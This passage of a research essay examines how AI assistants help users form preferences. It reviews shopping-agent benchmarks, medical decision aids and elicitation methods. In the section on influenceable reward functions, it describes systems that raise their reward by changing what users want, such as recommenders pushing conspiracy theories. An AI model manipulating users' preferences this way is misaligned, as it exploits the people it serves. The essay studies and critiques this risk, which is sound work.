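When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received every preference at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time, averaged over the three catalogs. When it had to help users form their preferences, team accuracy was 27.7%. GPT-5.2's results help explain the drop. Its team accuracy was 57.0% when a question could unlock any feature, and 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation. In the latter setting, no model did better than 56% in any catalog. GPT-5.2 reached 56% with clothes but only 6% with books, where the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini did best, at 20%.

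The main failure was that users learned little from the conversations. No model helped them form views on more than 54% of the relevant features. Agents often showed an item but described only the features the user had already mentioned, and none explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said.

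Some users also failed to recognize good recommendations. GPT-5.2 put the target among its five suggestions for 65% of clothing shoppers, but only 56% picked it. Some of the agents' reports left out features or got them wrong, and some users still had too few opinions to tell the five items apart.

Replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's team accuracy from 36% to 46%. Giving agents access to the customer's past ratings and purchases didn't help, and GPT-4.1 mini's average fell to about 24%. An agent can see from a history what the customer chose before, but it still has to use that information to teach the customer something.

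Newer models have overtaken all five tested and may do better, but CoShop's software page doesn't list scores for them. New scores might not be comparable with the earlier ones, because the simulated user now runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 by default and the original experiments used a different model.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark that tested models of about the same age or older, found a similar weakness. Some of its simulated users form a preference only when the agent mentions something new. For example, a runner may not know that shoes can have carbon-fiber plates until an agent shows them a pair. In shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80% on preferences that users had but didn't mention, and 23% on triggered ones. However, the 100 shopping tasks contained only about 35 triggered preferences. On travel bookings, which had about 175, the model scored 65% on triggered preferences.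 Prompting the model to consider its uncertainty before each step made almost no difference.

### A user who can't form the wrong preference

CoPref leaves out the main danger of helping someone form a preference, which is that the agent may change what they come to want. Each simulated user has a fixed target, and every preference they form matches it. If the target is a loose gray sweater, the user may or may not learn that they want something loose and gray, but they can't come to want a tight red one because the agent praised it. An agent that says loose sweaters are more comfortable and one that says tight sweaters are more flattering would both lead this user to the same preference.

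Although Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, the conversation in CoShop only uncovers them. This also makes talking about more features look better than it may be, because CoPref always treats coming to care about a feature as progress. A real shopper who hears about 37 features might start to care about seams because the agent brought them up. People using shopping agents gave more weight to the features the agent included.

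The target itself is a doubtful standard. The customer may have bought that sweater because the shop put it at the top of the page, and might have been just as happy with several others. They may also never have formed a view about most of its 37 features.

Another weakness of CoShop is that it infers which features customers understand from what they pick, instead of asking them. It treats a feature as a search feature if the customer picks it more often than the catalog's mix would predict, and as an experience feature if they pick it at about the predicted rate. By this rule, 97 of the 100 clothing shoppers need to see an example before they can say whether they want a hood, though most people could just answer the question. The benchmark therefore probably makes clarifying questions look less useful than they are.

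*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a similar kind of user. In its example, someone wants an essay about a hard lesson in a "unique tone" but can't say what that means. They realize they want something personal but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The simulated users have a tree of increasingly specific wishes, and the model earns a point for each one it helps them discover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is discovery, not construction. Their model can bring out only wishes the simulated user was already disposed to have.

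They also tested the trained model with 75 real people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of the same model. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version. With about 25 people in each group, the difference is about one person. The trained version did receive high ratings earlier in the conversation. But the ratings don't show whether people found the piece they had wanted all along or grew to like the one they were offered.

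*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses 2,939 simulated conversations in which preferences can be established, uncertain or revised. An assistant can fail by asking too much or by not asking. However, the simulator sets each preference change in advance, so the assistant's replies can't change a user's preferences for the worse.

### Two true explanations

Suppose an assistant asks a new user whether it should remember their conversations, and the user has never thought about it. They ask what difference it would make. The assistant could say either of these:

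- "If I remember our conversations, you won't have to explain your situation again each time."
- "If I remember our conversations, something you mention today could affect my answers months from now."

Both statements are true and give the user a real reason. But a user who hears the first may well turn memory on, while one who hears the second may leave it off. Either could later sincerely defend the choice using the reason the assistant gave.

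CoPref would count both explanations as successes, because both unlock the feature. For a real user, the choice of explanation may determine which preference they form. The assistant could give both reasons, and usually should, but it would still have to put one first, and query theory predicts that the first would have more influence. It would also have to leave out other considerations, such as who else uses the account. An assistant can't explain something to an undecided person without influencing them, so we need to ask which kinds of influence are acceptable.

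### When a system gains by changing what the user wants

As Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, a system that aims to satisfy people may do better by making them easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. In the usual mathematics of training by reward, one fixed function scores everything the system does. In theirs, the score also depends on the user's state of mind, θ, which the system's earlier actions may have changed. Over three steps, the total is

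score = R_θ0(a₀) + R_θ1(a₁) + R_θ2(a₂)

where a is the system's action at each step and R_θ is how someone in state of mind θ would rate it.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the idea and rates it −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of the same at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero. What the system should do over three steps then depends on whose ratings count:

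| Whose ratings count | Score for showing the theories three times | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | Shows them |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | Shows them |
| Both versions of Bob, who must agree | The original Bob objects | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximize clicks to the second row. They compare the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback to the third row, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

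Using the first row for everyone can trap people in the views they started with. If Bob had arrived as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. The first row also doesn't suit users who have not yet formed a preference, since they have no starting view to protect.

The rule in the last row avoids both problems by letting the system act only if every version of the user who could result would prefer the action to inaction. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed this rule, point out that it may forbid every action. Inaction also influences a user who has asked for help with a decision, because it leaves them to form a view from other sources, such as the next article they read or a relative who calls.

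Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help. If it optimized only for Bob's next rating, it wouldn't show him conspiracy theories, because the first one would lower its reward by 100 points. But it would still show him clickbait, which brings immediate reward and disappoints him later.

We can't tell from the ratings alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose someone with back pain hates their exercises at first and rates being encouraged to do them at −100, but after a few days is glad of the encouragement and rates it +100. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, but most people would still want the assistant to encourage the exercises, because they have opinions about exercise and conspiracy theories that aren't in the formula.

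Kim and colleagues' model gets a point in training whenever a user discovers a new wish. This is harmless with simulated users, whose wishes are fixed in advance. But if a company gave the same reward for real users' new wishes, it would be training its system to make people want more things, even though the system was designed to help them.

### Five limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and proposes five limits on how they do so. The table applies these limits to the user deciding about memory.

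| Criterion | What it requires | For the user deciding about memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting people's immediate wants against their goals, identity or values | Don't use convenience to win over someone who cares deeply about privacy |
| Reflective endorsement | People should still approve of what happened when they look back | Months later, the user is content with how they came to decide |
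| Bounded influence | Keep the size and speed of any change in preferences within limits, compared with a baseline | The user's view ends up near the one they would have formed with, say, a human adviser |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't add to factual errors that affect preferences | The user has no more false beliefs about memory than before |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when it is unclear what someone wants | The user can easily reverse the decision and delete what the assistant saved |

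These criteria would rule out many things, such as false claims about memory or a setting that is hard to undo. But they don't provide a way to choose between the two true explanations, since both satisfy epistemic integrity and the user might later endorse either one. Reflective endorsement is a weak check by itself, and Bob would pass it, because people judge by their final preferences, which the system may have shaped.

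Bounding the assistant's influence doesn't resolve the problem either. In a hypothetical example, users rate memory from 0 to 10 and turn it on if their rating is above 5. A user who would have ended up at 5 without the assistant moves to 7 after the explanation about convenience, or to 3 after the one about lasting effects. Both changes are within a 3-point limit, but they lead to opposite decisions. People without a settled view are often near the middle, where a small push can change their decision.

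The baseline is also hard to know for these users. They had no earlier view for a system to compare with their later one, so the system has to estimate the view they would have formed some other way, which nobody observes.

Kanwal and Tran leave others to decide the baseline, the size of the limits and how to measure them, and say these decisions partly depend on moral judgments. They also think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. That seems right for unformed preferences, since a poor explanation of end-of-life care matters much more than a poor explanation of emoji settings.

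### Dialogue that prompts people to reflect

An assistant can ask people for their own reasons before suggesting others they might have missed. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) tested this with the value of respect in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. Their 21 participants watched a simulated farmer move among four orchards, one of them its own, and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed what each person's judgments depended on and offered alternatives. For example, it might tell someone that their judgments seemed to depend on whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and ask whether they also cared if the farmer picked up garbage or stole apples.

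Afterward, participants judged 50 new scenes, and the researchers tested how well a language model could predict 20 of those judgments. The model was right 68% of the time when given the whole dialogue, and 59% when given only what people had said before the system suggested anything, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

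These are useful gains from conversations of about 15 minutes, and they concern moral judgments, which are closer to people's values than preferences about sweaters are. Participants also meant very different things by "respect". They used 12 different considerations in total, and only one pair of people relied on the same set.

But as in the GATE study, participants made the test judgments after the conversation, and the conversation could have made them more predictable by changing their views. The interviews suggest it did change some participants' views. Many began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in your own orchard, and ended with a more complex one. Some said the system's suggestions had narrowed their definitions, and others said the system had led them to consider things they hadn't thought of. One participant in the crash study said their rules had stayed the same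 throughout.

The comparison also favors the full dialogue because the other predictions relied on what people had said before some of them changed their minds. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a later version of the work, describes users as constructing their preferences in these conversations. If so, it matters which alternatives the system happens to suggest.

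Reflection wasn't always the best way to predict people, either. In the crash study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's plain choices were right 79% of the time, compared with 65% for dialogue. Collecting 30 choices might take longer than a new user would tolerate, but it doesn't require the system to suggest reasons.

### What medical decision aids achieve

Doctors have been trying to help people form preferences for much longer than AI developers have. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options for a medical choice and the benefits and harms of each. Many include a value-clarification exercise, in which patients consider how much each outcome matters to them. Someone deciding whether to have back surgery might rate how important it is to relieve the pain faster, avoid an operation and get back to work. Some exercises then calculate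 which option best fits the ratings.

The 2024 Cochrane review of decision aids combined results from 209 studies. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge about their options than patients who received usual care, and about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale of how unclear they felt about their values. These results are for whole decision aids, so much of the improvement may come from the information in them.

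In a 2021 meta-analysis, Holly Witteman and colleagues found that exercises to help patients clarify their values reduced the share whose choice conflicted with those values by about four percentage points. Exercises that calculated how well each option fit the patient's ratings did better on this measure than other kinds.

The improvement is small, and it is hard to interpret for people who had no settled view. Researchers often judge whether a choice matches a patient's values by comparing it with ratings the patient gave in the same study. An exercise that drew attention to fast pain relief could raise both the patient's rating of fast relief and their interest in surgery. The choice would then match the ratings better, but the exercise would have changed both. Reports of feeling clearer are also hard to interpret, since someone who has heard only one side may feel very clear.

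The evidence on patient decision aids still applies more widely than the shopping studies, because many of the patients faced real decisions with lasting consequences. But it comes from a more controlled setting than a chat with an assistant. Doctors and patients can review a decision aid for balance before anyone uses it, and thousands of people then see the same version. An assistant writes a new explanation for each user, so nobody has checked whether an explanation about memory or surgery left out the reason that would have changed that person's mind.

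## Ways of asking, inferring and storing that resist artifacts

If people construct their preferences while answering questions, the questioner is partly responsible for the result. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare eliciting preferences to architecture, which builds something new, rather than archaeology, which uncovers something already there. They call for a "building code" for questions, which lists faults that can arise as people construct a preference, such as judging one option without considering the alternatives, and offers guidelines for reducing them.

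Payne and colleagues add that the rules for eliciting preferences should depend on whether the aim is to predict what people will do or to help them settle what they want. An assistant that only needs to predict whether a user will read a long reply should ask in conditions like those of ordinary use, including the usual defaults and distractions. If it is helping the user settle what they want, it should remove as many of those influences as it can.

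### Asking in more than one way

Telling people in advance what they will be asked about doesn't necessarily stop the order of the questions from affecting their answers. Payne has described a survey in which people said how much they would pay for five environmental programs, including preventing oil spills and reintroducing red wolves. Although the researchers told everyone about all five programs in advance, people offered much more for a program when it came first. People who began with oil spills, the program they valued most, also offered more for birds, salmon and clear air than people who began with wolves.

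The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means giving different people different orders or wordings so that the effects cancel out in the average. It requires no extra questions, and a company can do it by varying its setup questions at random. But it corrects only the average, so a user who heard about oil spills first still has inflated numbers in their own profile.

To protect a single user's profile from artifacts, an assistant has to ask that user about the same value in two ways, which doubles the number of questions. The second question should be worded so that agreeing with it implies the opposite of agreeing with the first, because Rodemann and colleagues say the tendency to agree is one of the biases that don't shrink as the data grow.

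An assistant could also mix methods, for example by asking for a choice and then a rating. In Payne's survey, oil spills ranked first whichever way people answered, and ratings of importance captured people's stable views better than dollar amounts did. An assistant could likewise store "cares more about accuracy than tone" if a choice and a rating both support it, without storing a number for how much more. This requires one extra question per preference, and some users will resent it. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study in which people liked a decision-support system less when it forced them to make explicit tradeoffs.

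More ambitious versions of the code teach people how to answer. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued that asking people to price nature in one step is unrealistic, and proposed breaking the judgment into parts. Anderson and Clemen later tested a three-step process in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*. People practiced the judgments with supplied values, then used the method on a familiar decision of their own, and then turned to the real problem. The resulting weights seemed free of the prominence effect, which probably influenced the road-safety choices. But the only participants were two managers of oyster habitats. A user planning a parent's care might sit through two rounds of practice, but someone who wants to know why their back hurts won't.

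The simplest precaution is to offer "no view" as an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" shifted the distribution of answers dramatically. Apparently, many people who give an opinion would withhold it if they could. The option has to be as easy to pick as the others and mustn't sound like a failure. Busy people may also pick it to skip the question, so "no view" may sometimes mean "not now". For an assistant, mistaking "not now" for "no view" is usually less harmful than recording a view the user doesn't hold, because an empty entry can be filled later. If the user has no view because they don't understand the question, the assistant can explain it or show examples.

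### Training people to fit the model

The opposite approach is to keep the system's model of how people answer and get people to answer the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. People watched pairs of short clips and said which path they preferred.

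A learning system could interpret those answers in at least two ways, assuming that people prefer either the clip with more points or the clip with better decisions. Suppose the vehicle in one clip takes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In the other, it takes three moves straight toward the goal but doesn't arrive before the clip ends, for a total of −3. The first clip has more points but the second has better decisions, so a system that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the answer.

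Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward one rule or the other:

- They displayed the relevant score beside each clip.
- They taught people to calculate it, with practice and feedback.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Displaying the score and teaching people both worked well in the original game. When trained people moved to a new game, the points rule carried over but the decisions rule did not, possibly because learning to calculate the decisions rule had tired them. Changing the question had small effects, and with nine people in each group, only the shift toward immediate outcomes was statistically significant. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people toward a different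 one. Still, in eight of the ten comparisons, a system that learned from the influenced answers more often played the game nearly perfectly.

This training can remove an artifact or add one, depending on whether people already had a definite goal. The researchers had taught everyone the point values, so each person had a known goal, which the training did not change. The question "Which path do you prefer?" was ambiguous, and the training specified which reading to use, much like telling people to answer in miles rather than kilometers.

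A new user has no table of points. They may choose one explanation of back pain when asked "Which reply is more complete?" and another when asked "Which reply would help you sooner?" An assistant could train the user to answer either question consistently. Its predictions would improve in both cases, so better predictions would no longer be evidence that it understood the user. If the questions are meant as equivalent ways of asking what the user wants, the training adds an artifact and makes it harder to detect. If they aren't equivalent, the designer decides which one matters by choosing which to train the user on.

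Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a way to use several questions that avoids this problem. People can say both that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A system that collects judgments about outcomes and about decisions, and labels which is which, learns more than it would from either kind alone. An assistant could similarly store "finds long replies more complete" and "finds short replies more useful before work" as separate facts.

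### Allowing for users with no settled view

In the earlier example, three yeses to leading questions made an assistant 98.5% sure that a user wanted thorough explanations, because the assistant considered only users who want thoroughness and users who want brevity. Suppose it adds a third kind of user, who has no settled view and says yes to either offer 80% of the time. Users with a view still give the answer that fits it 80% of the time, and the assistant starts by treating all three kinds as equally likely.

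The chance of three yeses to thoroughness is 0.8³ = 0.512 for a user who wants thoroughness, 0.2³ = 0.008 for one who wants brevity and 0.512 for one with no view. Dividing each by their sum, 1.032, gives the first row of the table. The other rows add or substitute a reversed question, "Would you like a short explanation?"

| Answers | Wants thorough | Wants brief | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
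| Three yeses to thorough | 49.6% | 0.8% | 49.6% |
| Three yeses to thorough, then yes to short | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Three yeses to thorough, then no to short | 80% | 0.3% | 20% |
| One yes to thorough, then yes to short | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| One yes to thorough, then no to short | 76% | 5% | 19% |

The three yeses rule out a wish for brevity but don't distinguish a user who wants thoroughness from one who has no view and agrees to everything. The reversed question does distinguish them, and its expected information gain after three yeses is now 0.28 bits, compared with 0.01 bits for a fourth question about thoroughness. In the model without the third kind of user, the gain from the reversed question was only 0.02 bits. A system that chooses questions by information gain will therefore ask the reversed question once its model includes people who have no view.

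The last two rows show that the assistant can save questions by reversing one. A yes followed by a no to the reversed question gets it to 76%, nearly as far as four questions about thoroughness do.

These figures depend on assumptions that a company would have to check. If users with no view said yes only half the time, the probability of thoroughness after three yeses would be 79%. For a question that few people have thought about, the starting probability of "no view" should also be higher than a third. Starting it at 60%, with 20% for each of the other two, reduces the 76% in the last row to 55%.

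A user who has just accepted a thorough explanation may also turn down a short one only to be consistent, so the refusal would be weaker evidence than the table implies. Asking the reversed question on another day, about another task, should help. This adds no questions, but the assistant has to wait before it can rely on the answer.

### Estimating the taste and the push together

A system can also try to measure how much an offer's presentation influences people's choices. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) models shoppers who see some products with a label such as "bestseller" or "recommended". An unlabeled product has utility u for a given shopper, and a label adds v, which is never negative. Both can vary from shopper to shopper.

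An assistant's offer works like a label on one of the options. In the earlier example, the user slightly preferred short explanations, by 0.4, and offering either a thorough or a short explanation raised its utility by the same amount. Suppose instead that offering a thorough explanation adds 1.2 to its utility, while offering a short one adds 0.4.

| Question | Utility of thorough minus short | Share of answers favoring thorough |
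|---|---|---|
| "Short or thorough?" | −0.4 | 40% |
| "Would you like a thorough explanation?" | −0.4 + 1.2 = +0.8 | 69% |
| "Would you like a short explanation?" | −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 | 31% |

If a system asks only the two leading questions and averages the results, it gets zero and concludes that the user doesn't care. It needs the neutral question too, because it has to find three numbers, the user's taste and the push from each leading question. The neutral question gives the taste directly, and subtracting the taste from each of the other two results gives the pushes.

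The same principle holds with more options. One version of Cheung and Masatlioglu's model uses a single set of weights for the whole population. In that version, researchers can determine every weight, apart from the overall scale, by observing what people choose when no product is labeled, when each product is the only one labeled, and when each pair of products is labeled.

The general model can also be tested, because some patterns of choice would contradict it. In one of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 70% of people choose product A when nothing has a label. The share falls to 45% when either B or C has one, and to 10% when both do. The model rules out this pattern, even though it looks like ordinary persuasion. Each label alone draws 25% of people away from A, so both together should draw away at most 50%. Anyone who resists each label separately should resist both, which leaves at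 least 20% choosing A. A share of 10% means that the labels have some other effect, such as making A look like the product nobody recommends.

One new user can't provide enough answers for any of this. The company would have to assign the three questions at random to many users, estimate the average push and then correct each new user's answer by that amount, without asking the new user any extra questions. But people differ in how easily they go along with an offer, and an average correction will wrongly discount the yes of someone who knew what they wanted. Some people also react against recommendations, and the model can't represent them because it assumes that v is never negative.

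The model also includes a taste, u, for every user, even those who don't have one. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point in reply to researchers who would handle inconsistent answers with richer models of error. They argue that an answer with no information about a person's values needs different treatment from one that is informative within a particular frame, and that a single error model doesn't distinguish the two. A system could estimate the push and also keep "no settled view" as a separate possibility.

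### Acting without settling the question

The assistant has to reply even if it can't tell what the user wants. It could act on the most likely preference, or it could choose a reply that does tolerably well across the whole range of possible preferences. Craig Boutilier and colleagues have developed the second approach for systems that elicit preferences, using a rule called minimax regret. A reply's regret is how much worse it is than the best available reply, given what the user really wants. The rule picks the reply whose largest possible regret is smallest.

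Let w be the weight a user puts on thoroughness, from 0 to 1. A long reply is worth 10w to them and a short one 10(1 − w). A summary with optional detail underneath is worth 6 whatever w is. The assistant knows only that w is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Reply | Value if w = 0.2 | Value if w = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Short | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Summary with optional detail | 6 | 6 | 2 |

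The summary is not the best reply at either end of the range, but it is never more than 2 points worse than the best. The user can also reveal something by opening or ignoring the detail, without answering a question.

The same calculation can show whether another question is worth asking. Suppose the assistant asks about thoroughness and the answer narrows w to between 0.5 and 0.8. The long reply is now the safest choice, and the largest possible regret falls from 2 points to 1. But if the user was only being agreeable and w is really 0.2, the regret from the long reply is 6 points. This limit on regret holds only if the true value of w is inside the range, so an assistant should narrow the range only when answers to opposite framings agree, as in Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous ranking.

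*Preference Programming*, a review of methods that work with incomplete information about preferences, concludes that these methods can do better than conventional decision analysis when asking is burdensome. For an assistant, the burden includes the user's time and any artifacts a question might create.

One drawback of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. Even with good evidence that nearly all physical therapists want detail, an assistant using it would still hedge with a physical therapist, because a few might not. Some decisions also don't allow hedging. A summary can include both a short and a long explanation, but there is no middle option when a patient is deciding whether to have an operation.

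### Showing people their contradictions

When a user's answers conflict, the assistant could point this out and ask which one they stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students, who were choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They first offered people general rules, such as that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should also choose A over C. If someone accepted a rule, it would be used to make a choice for them, possibly for real money. People accepted such rules about 85% of the time but accepted reversed versions, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, only about 10% of the time, so they evidently weren't agreeing to everything.

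People then made 33 choices between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| What people did about the conflict | Share of conflicts |
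|---|---|
| Kept the rule and changed their choices to fit it | 47% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% |

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports similar results with 596 students who made imaginary retirement investments. In one comparison, students chose between the same two investments twice, once with the chances split into stages and once with them multiplied out. When their choices differed, they saw both and said whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Reconsidering didn't help with one rule, about whether a choice should depend on things that might have happened but didn't.

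Both experiments support the idea that many contradictions are mistakes by people's own standards. But showing someone a contradiction is also a frame, because it suggests that something needs fixing. Benjamin and colleagues name this pressure as the main limitation of all such methods. To measure it, they also asked people to reconsider choices that were already consistent, and people changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones. People therefore rarely change their answers merely because someone asks. But the comparison doesn't show how many would change them to avoid looking inconsistent, because consistent choices create no such embarrassment.

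Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules are a better check, because people who had accepted one were much more likely to drop it when it conflicted with their choices. In a shorter online version, however, people with lower scores on a test of careful thinking were the most likely to change their choices to match the rules. They may have made more careless choices to begin with, or been more willing to defer to a rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main approaches in this field as involving some "education" or "preaching".

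An assistant could easily preach without meaning to. These two messages report the same facts:

- "You've picked the short reply three times lately. Should I stop writing long ones?"
- "You told me you like thorough explanations, but you've been getting short ones. Should I go back to long ones?"

Both messages encourage the user to say yes, and they lead to opposite entries in the profile. A better message would be "You've gone for both long and short explanations. Does it depend on what you're doing, or do you not mind?" This leaves the user free to keep both answers, as people did in more than a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. A company could test for framing effects by varying which answer the assistant mentions first and checking whether users still reach the same conclusions.

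An assistant needs to ask only one question per conflict. The experiments took much longer, with students spending an average of 53 to 73 minutes on each session of the retirement survey. The students were also applying rules of logic to bets, where most people can see the appeal of being consistent. Someone torn between honesty and kindness toward a friend may not be breaking any rule they would accept, and asking them to reconcile their answers could push them to simplify a view that was complicated for good reasons.

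### Recording where a preference came from

Most of these precautions are wasted if the profile ends up with an entry that reads only "prefers thorough explanations". The assistant needs to store how it learned the preference, which programmers call provenance. For the back-pain user's first yes, a fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preference | Thorough explanations |
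| Source | The user said yes to "Would you like a thorough explanation?" |
| Alternatives on offer | None |
| Task | Back pain |
| Type | Stated, in reply to an offer |
| Preferences inferred from it | Worked examples |
| Review | After three months, or sooner if the user asks for something shorter |

Keeping stated and inferred preferences apart stops the assistant from counting one answer twice, as in the earlier case about worked examples. Because the two entries are linked, the assistant can also remove the inferred preference, or at least reconsider it, if the user deletes the stated one.

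Early answers should also count for less as time passes, since people's preferences change and some were never firm. In one set of experiments that Pommeranz and colleagues describe, people who were still making up their minds came to care more about the features of the option they were choosing and less about those of the one they were rejecting. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied how long such preferences last.

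When an entry expires, the assistant could slowly return to what it would assume about a typical user, instead of deleting the entry or asking again, which would create another framed answer. For example, it could take the square root of the odds every three months. If it starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the user wants thoroughness, or 80%, it will be 67% sure after three months and 59% sure after six. The right speed is a guess, and it should differ between entries. A preference that the user volunteered and has acted on many times should last much longer than one they merely agreed to. A commitment such as vegetarianism shouldn't fade just because the user hasn't mentioned it lately.

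Users can correct an entry more easily if they can see what it does. In design sessions run by Pommeranz and colleagues, participants found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences were linked to the outcomes a system recommended. An assistant could show the entry next to two versions of a reply, one written with it and one without. This is a better test than asking "Is this right?", because people often accept false statements about their own choices. But participants didn't want to spend effort where it seemed unnecessary, so the assistant should show an entry when it is about to affect something important instead of making the user review a long list.

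Showing users where an entry came from could backfire. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a finding by Thomas Kramer that people are more likely to accept recommendations that match their measured preferences when they can easily see how the system measured those preferences. A user who reads "You said yes to a thorough explanation on March 3" might think "I was only being polite", or take it as proof that they like thorough explanations. Fuller records also raise a privacy problem, since they keep more of what people said.

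### A protocol for five questions

The table combines these methods for the back-pain user. The assistant starts from what typical users want, because in tests of CAPE, that alone did nearly as well as asking five questions. Until it has good evidence, it sends a summary with optional detail.

| Question | What researchers have tested | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "What do you need the explanation for?" | Open questions about people's reasons helped systems predict their later judgments | Asking this first, before the assistant mentions any options |
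| 2. "Which of these two openings is more useful, or doesn't it matter?", with the order chosen at random | Examples helped people state preferences, and a "don't know" option changed survey answers | That the combination produces fewer artifacts in an assistant |
| 3. On a later task, an offer of the opposite of what the user picked | Opposite wordings can lead people to different choices | Using the second answer to detect users with no settled view |
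| 4. If the answers conflict, "Does it depend on what you're doing, or do you not mind?" | People revised about half of their conflicting choices between lotteries | That people revise preferences about replies, or values, in the same way |
| 5. After some weeks, "Here is what I saved and why. Keep it, change it or delete it?" | People liked seeing how their preferences affected outcomes | That this leads them to remove artifacts |

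If the second and third answers agree, the assistant can use the fourth question for another subject. The protocol still takes weeks and settles only one or two preferences, while an assistant that took every yes at face value would record five. For a reply about back pain, that may be too much trouble, and the summary alone might be enough. For a decision about end-of-life care, five questions are too few, and the assistant should treat the answers as material for a conversation with the family and a doctor.

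Nobody has tested the whole protocol. A company could test it by giving half of its new users an opening question that favors thoroughness and the other half one that favors brevity, then following the same steps with everyone. If the protocol works, the two groups' profiles should look alike after a few months. The company would also need a comparison in which the assistant stored the first answer, because the profiles might have converged without the protocol.
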